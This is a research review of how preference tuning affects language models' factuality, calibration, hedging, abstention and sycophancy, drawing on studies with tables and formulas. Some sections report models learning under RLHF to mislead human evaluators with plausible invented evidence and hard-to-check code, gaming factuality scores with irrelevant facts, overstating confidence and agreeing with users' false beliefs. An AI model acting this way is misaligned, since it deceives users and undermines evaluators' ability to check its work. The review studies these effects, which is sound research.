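*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares SFT on Wikipedia-based reference texts with SFT on the model's own texts, using three 7-billion-parameter models and three subjects (biographies, plots and medical terms). The training texts had the same number of claims in each condition, so length couldn't explain the differences. When a program removed claims that the reference text didn't support, the model's own texts gave higher accuracy than the reference texts in all nine combinations of model and subject. When it removed claims at random, they did so in only six. For Mistral on medical terms, accuracy was 56.8% with the reference texts and 41.1% with the randomly trimmed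 texts.

The best filter in the study was a small classifier that used the model's internal activations, and not the reference text at that stage, to predict whether each claim was true. Mistral's biographies reached 76.6% accuracy with this filter, compared with 69.5% when the reference text was the filter, even though the training claims were less accurate. This supports the unfamiliar-facts idea, since training on true claims that are unfamiliar to the model seems to do more harm than training on familiar false ones.

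Length also affected accuracy here. Training with random trimming alone raised Mistral's accuracy on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4% and cut the number of claims from 63 to about 13. Some of that gain may come from the model declining to answer, which it did 28.5% of the time after this training and almost never before.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) tried FLAME's version of SFT on a newer model, Qwen 3 4B, and found no benefit. After training on human answers, 36.0% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 34.0% after training on answers it wrote itself, as in FLAME. They point out that a model's own answers contain its mistakes, which training may reinforce.

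They had more success removing individual claims from the human answers. An existing method, which drops claims to which the model assigns a low probability, raised the share of supported claims to 45.1%. The number of supported claims was practically the same (5,043 against 5,061 over 500 biographies), so false claims fell by about a third. Their own method tests the model on each claim and removes those it can't recall consistently. This raised the share to 56.2% and cut false claims by more than three quarters, but the model also made half as many supported claims and refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies.

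In a separate test, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data, and again found that unknown claims led to more false ones. The basic effect has held up, but there is less support for the claim that training a model on text it wrote itself prevents the effect. In online tuning, sampling from the current model keeps out unfamiliar facts from other authors but not the model's own false beliefs, so removing those depends on the reward.

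### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar answers

A reward model has the same problem with unfamiliar facts as the model it trains. If it has learned nothing about the actor in a biography, it can't distinguish a true birthplace from an invented one, so it gives the biography the typical score for unfamiliar answers in its training data.

Kang and colleagues showed how reward model errors affect online tuning. Their reward for an answer was 2 points for each correct fact and −3 for each false one, so adding a fact raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. If the model's guesses about obscure people are right 30% of the time, each guess should lose 1.5 points on average. But a reward model that overestimates their accuracy at 80% will give about 1 point per guess, and training will produce more guesses.

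They trained two reward models based on Llama 2 7B and used FActScore to label the training data for both. One learned from GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-3.5 knows many things that Llama doesn't, so its answers often scored high even on subjects unfamiliar to Llama, and the reward model greatly overrated Llama's own answers on such subjects. The other, which they call conservative, learned from Llama's answers. These were mostly wrong when Llama didn't know the subject, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

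PPO with each reward model gave these shares of true facts:

| Task | SFT only | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The conservative version made far fewer false claims and about as many true ones. Both PPO runs were online and used the same prompts and settings, so the gaps of 11 and 26 points come from the reward models' training data. Both reward models were meant to measure truth. Kang and colleagues didn't test a helpfulness reward model trained on other models' answers, but it would presumably overrate unfamiliar claims at least as badly, since its labels don't penalise falsehood directly.

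### Do newer models show the same effect?

The results are mixed. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary offline DPO to seven chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using public preference pairs. The share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to have noticeable factual errors rose for five models and fell for two. It rose from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B and fell from 42.4% to 30.2% for Qwen3-8B.

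Their training data may exaggerate the harm, because they added deliberately false answers and adjusted the mix of true and false ones. But this also allowed a useful test. They took the pairs in which the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, swapped the labels, and trained five of the models again with the same DPO loss. The error rate fell in every case. For Qwen2-7B it was 17.6%, slightly below where it started, and for Llama-3-8B it was 26.0%, almost exactly where it started. The answers and their authors hadn't changed, so for these models the preference labels explain most or all of the damage. (GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and judged the results, which probably flatters the correction.)

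A fully trained chat model can also make fewer false claims than one that has had only SFT. In Becker and colleagues' biography test, 60.5% of the claims from Alibaba's chat version of Qwen 3 4B were supported, compared with 36.0% after SFT on the human answers. The chat version also made more supported claims in total (6,100 against 5,061), even though it refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies. But the comparison covers everything Alibaba did after pretraining, so it doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed.

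FLAME's results have only partly replicated. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt FLAME at full size, using a newer judge and replacing the unreleased reward models with open ones. The final model's biography FActScore was 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. But it won only 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the standard tuned model, below the published 51.2%, so the extra accuracy came with some loss of helpfulness.

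Lin and colleagues measured a 2.4-point fall after helpfulness tuning, but the two biography scores differ by 6 points, which is a reason to treat that fall with caution. The increase from 26.8 to 35.0 false claims is harder to dismiss. Amatya and colleagues also found that checkers give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question, and that excluding these claims lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. A model can therefore raise its FActScore by padding an answer with safe, irrelevant facts.

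## What happens to calibration, hedging and abstention?

Preference tuning usually makes a language model more confident. Researchers have found this in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, in the confidence it states as a number and in its wording. It happens with both PPO and DPO. It is unclear whether online tuning increases confidence more than offline tuning. A brief search found no study that tunes the same starting model both online and offline with the same helpfulness reward and then measures calibration or hedging.

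Tuning can make a model both more certain and better calibrated, because it can also make the model more accurate. If an overconfident model's accuracy rises faster than its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls.

### Confidence in the token probabilities

According to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), two early reports found that models tend to be overconfident after reinforcement learning from human feedback, possibly because tuning sharpens their output by moving probability from the less likely answers to the most likely one. The reports are *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023).

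Newer measurements agree for some open models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four tuned models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions on academic, medical and elementary science topics. It took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled to add up to 1. The last two columns show the ECE after two repairs, described below.

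| Tuned model | Accuracy | ECE | After temperature scaling | After extra SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly for their poor calibration, so the numbers don't represent tuned models in general. They also tested Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, found it decently calibrated and left it out. Three of the four models were trained with DPO. Xiao and colleagues list the fourth, Vicuna, as trained with reinforcement learning, but its developers probably used only SFT. If so, its poor calibration can't come from preference tuning.

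Xiao and colleagues attribute tuned models' overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would split its probability 60 to 40. Tuned models tend to put much more than 60% on the preferred answer. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

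This effect can be strong at the optimum that PPO and DPO share. Suppose a calibrated starting model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and labelers also prefer the first answer 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimum raises the first answer's probability to 69% at β = 1, and to 98.9% at β = 0.1, a common value. The first answer is still right only 60% of the time, so at β = 0.1 the ECE on such questions rises from 0 to 0.39. The labelers made no systematic mistake, and the sharpening at the optimum would be the same for online and offline tuning.

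Temperature scaling is a simple way to check how much of the problem is sharpening. It divides the model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which flattens every distribution but leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. It removed 42% to 60% of the ECE in the four models. The other repair that Xiao and colleagues tried was a little more SFT, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. This removed 65% to 88% of the ECE and raised accuracy by one to four points. GPT-4 rated the repaired models' chat answers about as highly as the originals', so a model can be well calibrated on this kind of test and keep its preference tuning.

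*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT on general instruction data can also significantly degrade calibration, on a different kind of test. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished chat model therefore mixes the effects of SFT and preference tuning. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward slightly less than 100% probability for each token in the example answer, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset in the study, with little loss of accuracy.

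### GRPO and DPO from one starting model

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) come closest to making the missing comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba chat model, with GRPO, DPO and SFT, using the same data and 1,600 steps each time. The data covered the seven tasks in the final test, including mathematics, trivia and classifying news articles.

For tasks with fixed labels, they used the label's share of the probability as the model's confidence. For mathematics and trivia, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct, then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These are the averages over the seven tasks, with AUROC as the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

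| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO (online) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO (offline) | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

The offline model, trained with DPO, had lower calibration error, but the online model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Most of DPO's drop in AUROC comes from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The lower score is based on only about 80 wrong answers.

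Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but their averages show this only for DPO's AUROC. Both methods lowered the ECE. They attribute this to higher accuracy, which mechanically shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy, and that partly explains the drop. If confidence had stayed the same, GRPO's 2.4-point gain in accuracy would account for 0.024 of its 0.028 drop in ECE, and DPO's 3.1-point gain for 0.031 of its 0.046 drop. On trivia questions without supporting documents, however, the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with DPO while accuracy changed by less than a point, so something about the confidence itself must have improved there.

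The experiment is limited as evidence about helpfulness tuning for two reasons. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, so the "before" row includes the effects of that training. The experiment also used tasks with known answers, and DPO's pairs contrasted correct answers with wrong ones. The two methods might have had different effects if the training had rewarded helpfulness instead.

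SFT's good result may also not hold on other data. Xie and colleagues argue that SFT is naturally calibrated because it teaches a model to match how often each answer occurs in the data, while GRPO and DPO push it toward whichever answer scores higher. Matching those frequencies gives good calibration when the training data resemble the test, as they did here. The multilingual study trained on general instruction data and tested on a separate exam, which may be why it found the opposite.

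*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) also compares PPO with DPO, and tests a variant of DPO that gives less weight to doubtful pairs. PPO had a lower calibration error than DPO at every level of confidence. Among answers with 90% to 100% confidence, the error was 7.9 points with PPO and 9.2 with DPO. Among those below 50%, it was 1.6 with PPO and 1.8 with DPO. DPO had a slightly lower overall ECE than the SFT model (0.101 against 0.112).

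But the confidence scores in this study came from judge models and outside programs that checked the answers' claims, so they are weak evidence of whether the tuned model was less confident when it was wrong. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because DPO's overall error of 10.1 points is higher than its error at any confidence level, which is impossible for an ordinary weighted average of those errors. I would put little weight on the study's gap between PPO and DPO.

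### The confidence a model states

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, but they can ask a model how sure it is. Leng and colleagues asked several models to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared a PPO version of Llama-3-8B and a DPO version of Tulu-2-7B, an open model based on Llama 2, with the SFT models they were trained from. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the SFT models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the PPO and DPO models gave mostly high scores. The same pattern appeared on five other tests, including TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

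Leng and colleagues then ran PPO on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and also tested existing DPO models. The table shows their results averaged over the six tests, for prompts that asked for an answer without an explanation. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and is slightly higher otherwise.

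| Starting model | Tuning | Accuracy | ECE | Stated confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 51.5% | 0.426 | 94.1% |
| Same | PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95.2% |
| Same | PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 99.7% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 55.2% | 0.396 | 94.7% |
| Same | PPO | 55.7% | 0.401 | 95.8% |
| Same | PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 55.4% | 0.411 | 96.5% |
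| Same | DPO | 55.7% | 0.395 | 95.2% |
| Llama-3-Base | None | 42.7% | 0.523 | 95.0% |
| Same | DPO | 48.7% | 0.498 | 98.4% |

The starting models were already badly overconfident, so tuning had little room to make them more so. Ordinary PPO lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, counting prompts with and without an explanation, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. The model's stated confidence seems to have risen in all twelve, but accuracy usually rose more. The biggest change was on GSM8K with explanations, where accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257.

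The rows in which some training prompts asked for confidence are the most informative about online tuning, because in the ordinary PPO runs the model rarely had reason to state a number for the reward model to score. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, Llama-3-8B learned to claim near-certainty about almost everything. On professional exam questions, it was right half the time but stated about 99.6% confidence.

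Mistral-7B moved in the same direction but much less. Its run used a fifth of the learning rate and a KL penalty five times as strong, either of which would keep it closer to the starting model. It also used a different reward model.

Mistral-7B is the only model here with both PPO and DPO results from the same starting point, and the two ECEs differ by 0.006. This comparison is weak because another developer made the DPO version with different data and no shared reward. The Llama-3-Base result is more worrying for offline tuning. Meng and colleagues tuned this model on fixed UltraFeedback pairs. Few of those answers are likely to contain a confidence score, yet the model's stated confidence rose by about three points, apparently as a side effect.

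### Reward models that prefer high numbers

To find the source of the inflated confidence scores, Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a public dataset that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers, drawing high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, then used reward models to choose between the answers.

When two answers differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models tended to choose the one with the higher score. They did so even when both were copies of the worse answer from the original pair, for which low confidence would have been more fitting. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. Every reward model in the study had this bias to some degree, but it was weaker when the prompt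 hadn't asked for a confidence score.

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to stop PPO from rewarding empty confidence. One of them, PPO-M, gives the reward model some extra training before PPO begins. Each preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ appears once with a high score $h$ and once with a low score $l$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w,h)-r_\phi(x,y_w,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_l,l)-r_\phi(x,y_l,h)\big)\Big]$$

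The reward model thus learns to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average of recent rewards, $\bar r$. With $s$ as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

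$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

If the running average is 1 and an answer scores 2, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 2.8, while stating 10% lowers it to 1.2. If the answer scores 0, stating 90% lowers its reward to −0.8, while stating 10% raises it to 0.8.

The idea also works offline. CDPO adds PPO-M's two comparisons to the ordinary DPO loss. The table shows the six-test averages for the Llama models, again without explanations. The PPO and DPO runs started from different models, so the rows are comparable only within each group.

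| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 |
| DPO | 0.498 | 0.532 |
| DPO, then more DPO on the calibration pairs | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| DPO, then CDPO on the same pairs | 0.329 | 0.579 |

Both PPO fixes reduced the ECE but hardly changed the AUROC, which stayed close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Much of the improvement seems to come from lower confidence scores overall. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B favoured a score of 10 after ordinary PPO and 9 after PPO-M. Lowering an overconfident model's scores from 10 to 9 reduces its ECE but doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. For Mistral-7B, PPO-M cut the ECE from 0.401 to 0.327, while the AUROC fell from 0.540 to 0.516.

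CDPO did better, lowering Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.395 to 0.264 and raising its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.609. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs produced about half of that drop in ECE, but not the gain in AUROC. Training on offline data can therefore make a model state its confidence more sensibly if the pairs include examples of doing so.

None of the fixes lowered chat quality much. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a judge model grades out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. A stronger adjustment in PPO-C improved calibration further but lowered the chat score a little.

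Even with these fixes, both methods tie confidence to whether people or a reward model would rate the answer highly, not to whether it is true, so a popular falsehood would still get high confidence. Rewards that check correctness avoid this, and a later section covers them.

### Hedging in ordinary prose

Models rarely hedge unless asked to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine chat models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of Llama 2, on 284 exam questions. With an ordinary prompt, at most 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Zhou and colleagues then tried many added instructions, most of which asked the model to show how sure it was. On average across these prompts, 20% of answers contained an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge.

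The hedges carried some information about accuracy, since hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers with emphatic phrases were right 53% of the time. But the emphatic answers were still wrong nearly half the time.

Models seem to shift from hedging towards emphasis late in training. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned (SFT) versions hedged more often than they emphasised, and the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did the reverse. Llama 2's pretrained and chat versions differed in the same way, although that comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

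To look for the cause, Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. They used questions about capital cities and responses with 30 common phrasings, from "It's" to "I think it's". The average scores were:

| Style of answer | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 0.82 |
| Hedged | −1.86 |

If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers a plain answer to a hedged one is 99.7%. At β = 1, the formula for the optimum implies that tuning would reduce a model's hedging from 30% of such answers to about one in 800.

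It matters that plain answers score highest, because readers treat them as certain even though they make no claim to certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time and on hedged answers about 10% of the time. A reward that turns hedged answers into plain ones therefore removes the warning that would have led people to check.

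The preference data used to train the reward model have a much smaller bias, which is against hedging. The data come from four public datasets, including the HH comparisons and a set of summaries. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The labelers did not prefer emphasis, since emphatic texts also lost slightly to plain ones.

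The labelers may not have disliked hedging itself. They may have been reacting to hedged texts being less accurate or less useful in other ways, as the hedged exam answers were. The test with capital cities largely avoids this problem because only the phrasing varies. A 9% difference in how often texts win corresponds to a reward gap of less than 0.2, but the reward model's gap was 5.9. Either the reward model greatly exaggerated the labelers' preference, or very short answers about capital cities are too unlike its training data for the scores to mean much.

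### From biased labels to a tuned model

Offline tuning can pick up the bias directly from pairs in which a plain answer was preferred to a hedged one. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found, 100,000 pairs would include about 5,020 rejected answers with a hedge and 4,470 preferred ones, a difference of about 550. This is a small training signal, and it is spread over many kinds of hedge.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the problem should affect DPO too, but they didn't test it. Leng and colleagues tested it for numerical confidence. A DPO model can also serve as a reward model, because the change in an answer's probability relative to the reference model works as a score ($h_\theta$). The DPO version of Tulu-2-7B gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, as the separate reward models did, so training on fixed pairs had been enough to produce the bias.

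In online tuning, the bias reaches the model through the reward model, which may also exaggerate it. In the PPO run with confidence prompts, for example, Llama-3-8B began to state its confidence during training, and the biased reward then pushed that confidence close to the maximum. With an unbiased reward model, the same training would have corrected the model's stated confidence, which is roughly what PPO-M was meant to do.

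This evidence fits the earlier prediction that online tuning follows the reward model's bias while offline tuning changes hedging as a side effect, but it doesn't show which does more damage in practice. Finding out would require tuning the same model both ways with the same reward, matching the two versions for KL distance or chat quality, and counting the hedges in their answers.

### When should the model decline to answer?

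Abstention is the least studied of the three. None of these studies reports how often a model declines to answer before and after helpfulness tuning. The refusal counts given earlier for ChatGPT and Qwen 3 4B come from finished chat models that had many kinds of training, so they don't isolate the effect of helpfulness tuning. A reward model that penalizes "I think it's" may well penalize "I don't know" even more, but Zhou and colleagues didn't score refusals.

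Calibration does affect how well a model could abstain. A developer can set a threshold and have the system decline whenever the model's confidence is below it. Xie and colleagues used such a threshold to decide when Qwen3-4B-Instruct should look up documents before answering a trivia question, and the same numbers show how often it would have declined:

| Threshold | Share of questions below it, original model | Share below it, after SFT |
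|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 57.6% |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 83.5% |

Only 5.6% of the original model's answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9, so moving the confidence threshold for answering hardly changed how many questions it answered. Even with a threshold of 0.9, it would have answered 69% of the questions, although it could answer only 54% correctly. After SFT, about 82% of answers were in the middle range, so a developer could adjust how cautious the system was by moving the threshold.

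Xie and colleagues attribute the original pattern to reinforcement learning, and they report that the GRPO and DPO versions still had confidence sharpened in the same way. The original model had already been trained with GRPO, so we can't tell from this experiment whether offline tuning alone would have produced the pattern.

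## Do tuned models become more convincing when they are wrong, or agree with users more?

Both can happen, but the evidence doesn't show that online sampling causes either. In the best-known experiment, people accepted many more wrong answers after PPO than before it, although flaws in the training set-up probably made the increase larger. Some kinds of preference tuning also make a model agree with users more often, and one of the clearest increases came from offline DPO. None of the studies below tunes the same starting model online and offline with the same reward.

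### Wrong answers that people accept

If raters can't spot a mistake, a reward learned from their ratings can't penalise it, so online training may make a wrong answer more convincing without correcting it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this fools people as well as reward models. In their reading task, Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens from a dataset called QuALITY. It had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. In their programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every test (34 per problem on average). Both models went through SFT and then PPO, with these rewards:

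- For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments to questions of the same kind.
- A second reading run used a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons.
- For programming, a program earned 1 point if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, and this reward matched human verdicts better than true correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49).

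Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers about passages. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python evaluated the programs, and they had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which model had written an answer, and never saw the same question twice. Each task used 250 questions.

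| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that evaluators judged correct, rose in all three runs, while true correctness barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct. In the first row, evaluators chose between two options and ended up less accurate than random guessing.

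Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both the SFT model and the PPO model got wrong. Otherwise the rate could rise without the model becoming more persuasive. Suppose a model gets 30 easy and 30 hard questions wrong, and evaluators accept 20% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of those to hard ones. They accept 24 of the 60, or 40%. If tuning corrects 20 of the easy answers and changes nothing else, they accept 20 of the remaining 40 wrong answers, or 50%. The reading task has only two options per question, so the restriction also ensures that both models chose the same wrong answer and differ only in how they argue for it.

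The evaluators' comments suggest that the model's arguments became more consistent after PPO and its invented evidence more plausible, with made-up statistics in one case. The SFT model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other. Programs also became harder to read after PPO, so the students relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the students recognized more easily that it was wrong.

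The study can show that PPO with these rewards made wrong answers more convincing, but it has no offline arm, so it can't show that DPO on the same judgements would have done less harm. As a control, Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. The training was online in both cases, so online sampling alone doesn't explain the result.

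### How much came from the set-up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible. During PPO, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the passage. Under these conditions, the model could still learn to sound correct even though it couldn't learn to answer correctly. In a rerun of the original set-up, PPO taught the model to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

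Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward. They used Llama 3.1, gave full passages to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened its passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw, since the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

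The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply in which the original team defends the design as realistic. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that a reward model that isn't shown the passage represents a rater who has no time to read it. But the original paper doesn't mention either feature and presents the pipeline as standard.

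The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary PPO makes models misleading. It doesn't overturn the human results, because Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Their improved model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers were. The original experiment is best read as a test of what PPO does when neither the model nor the reward can check the facts. Helpfulness tuning can create similar conditions on obscure subjects, where the reward model has as little information as the model it scores.

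### What labelers reward and what training adds

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user against the evidence. If a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does, a sycophantic model answers yes.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed a tendency in the preference data for people to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after an adjustment for truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma and colleagues and others also saw some kinds of sycophancy grow after RLHF, but such before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of optimising it.

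Shapira and colleagues separate them with the optimum that PPO and DPO share. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false belief, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. After tuning, the share becomes

$$p^*=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, tuning has little agreement to amplify. Because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of exponentials, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the typical one. Suppose a model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, but the tenth is unusually tactful and scores 3. At β = 2, agreement rises from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.5, it falls to 15%, because the lower β gives the tactful corrections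 much more weight.

Harder optimisation doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Online sampling could reduce sycophancy, because the model writes a tactful correction in only one of twenty answers, and a fixed dataset with two answers per prompt would usually not include one.

To see which way real rewards lean, they took factual questions with a user's false belief attached and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Three public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On the rest, the reward favoured correction. (The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the scores may partly reflect a preference for an encouraging style.)

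Next they picked the highest-scoring of several answers from an SFT model. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward tended to be higher for agreement, and reduced it on the others. A PPO version of the same model was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase, $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, which is about 0.4 points in the example at β = 2, but they haven't tried it in training.

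### Offline tuning can do it too

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tracked sycophancy through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They used 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after offline DPO. The rate stayed about the same after a later stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

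In nearly half of the DPO pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer, so nobody had to judge the answers. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in to users 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped.

Hardly any of the data showed a model giving in. Only 4% of the full DPO dataset were conversations with more than one turn, and agreement with the user was slightly rarer in preferred answers (5.9%) than in rejected ones (6.4%). Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't help. Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through the DPO loss. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how much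 more likely the first model is than the second to write a given answer. Training therefore pushes the student toward everything that distinguishes the first model from the second, including habits that never appear directly in the data. Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

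The test may overstate the problem. Several challenges are orders to correct the answer, and the instructions require a single decisive reply, so the student may have partly learned to follow orders.

Tülu-3-8B became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. Its preference pairs came from many models, included some on-policy answers, and were labelled with GPT-4-style judging. When Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT model but had the large and tiny Qwen models write the pairs, the sycophancy rate more than doubled. The starting model, prompts and type of loss were the same, so the source of the answers and the way they were labelled determined whether sycophancy rose or fell.

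### Which stage makes a model give way?

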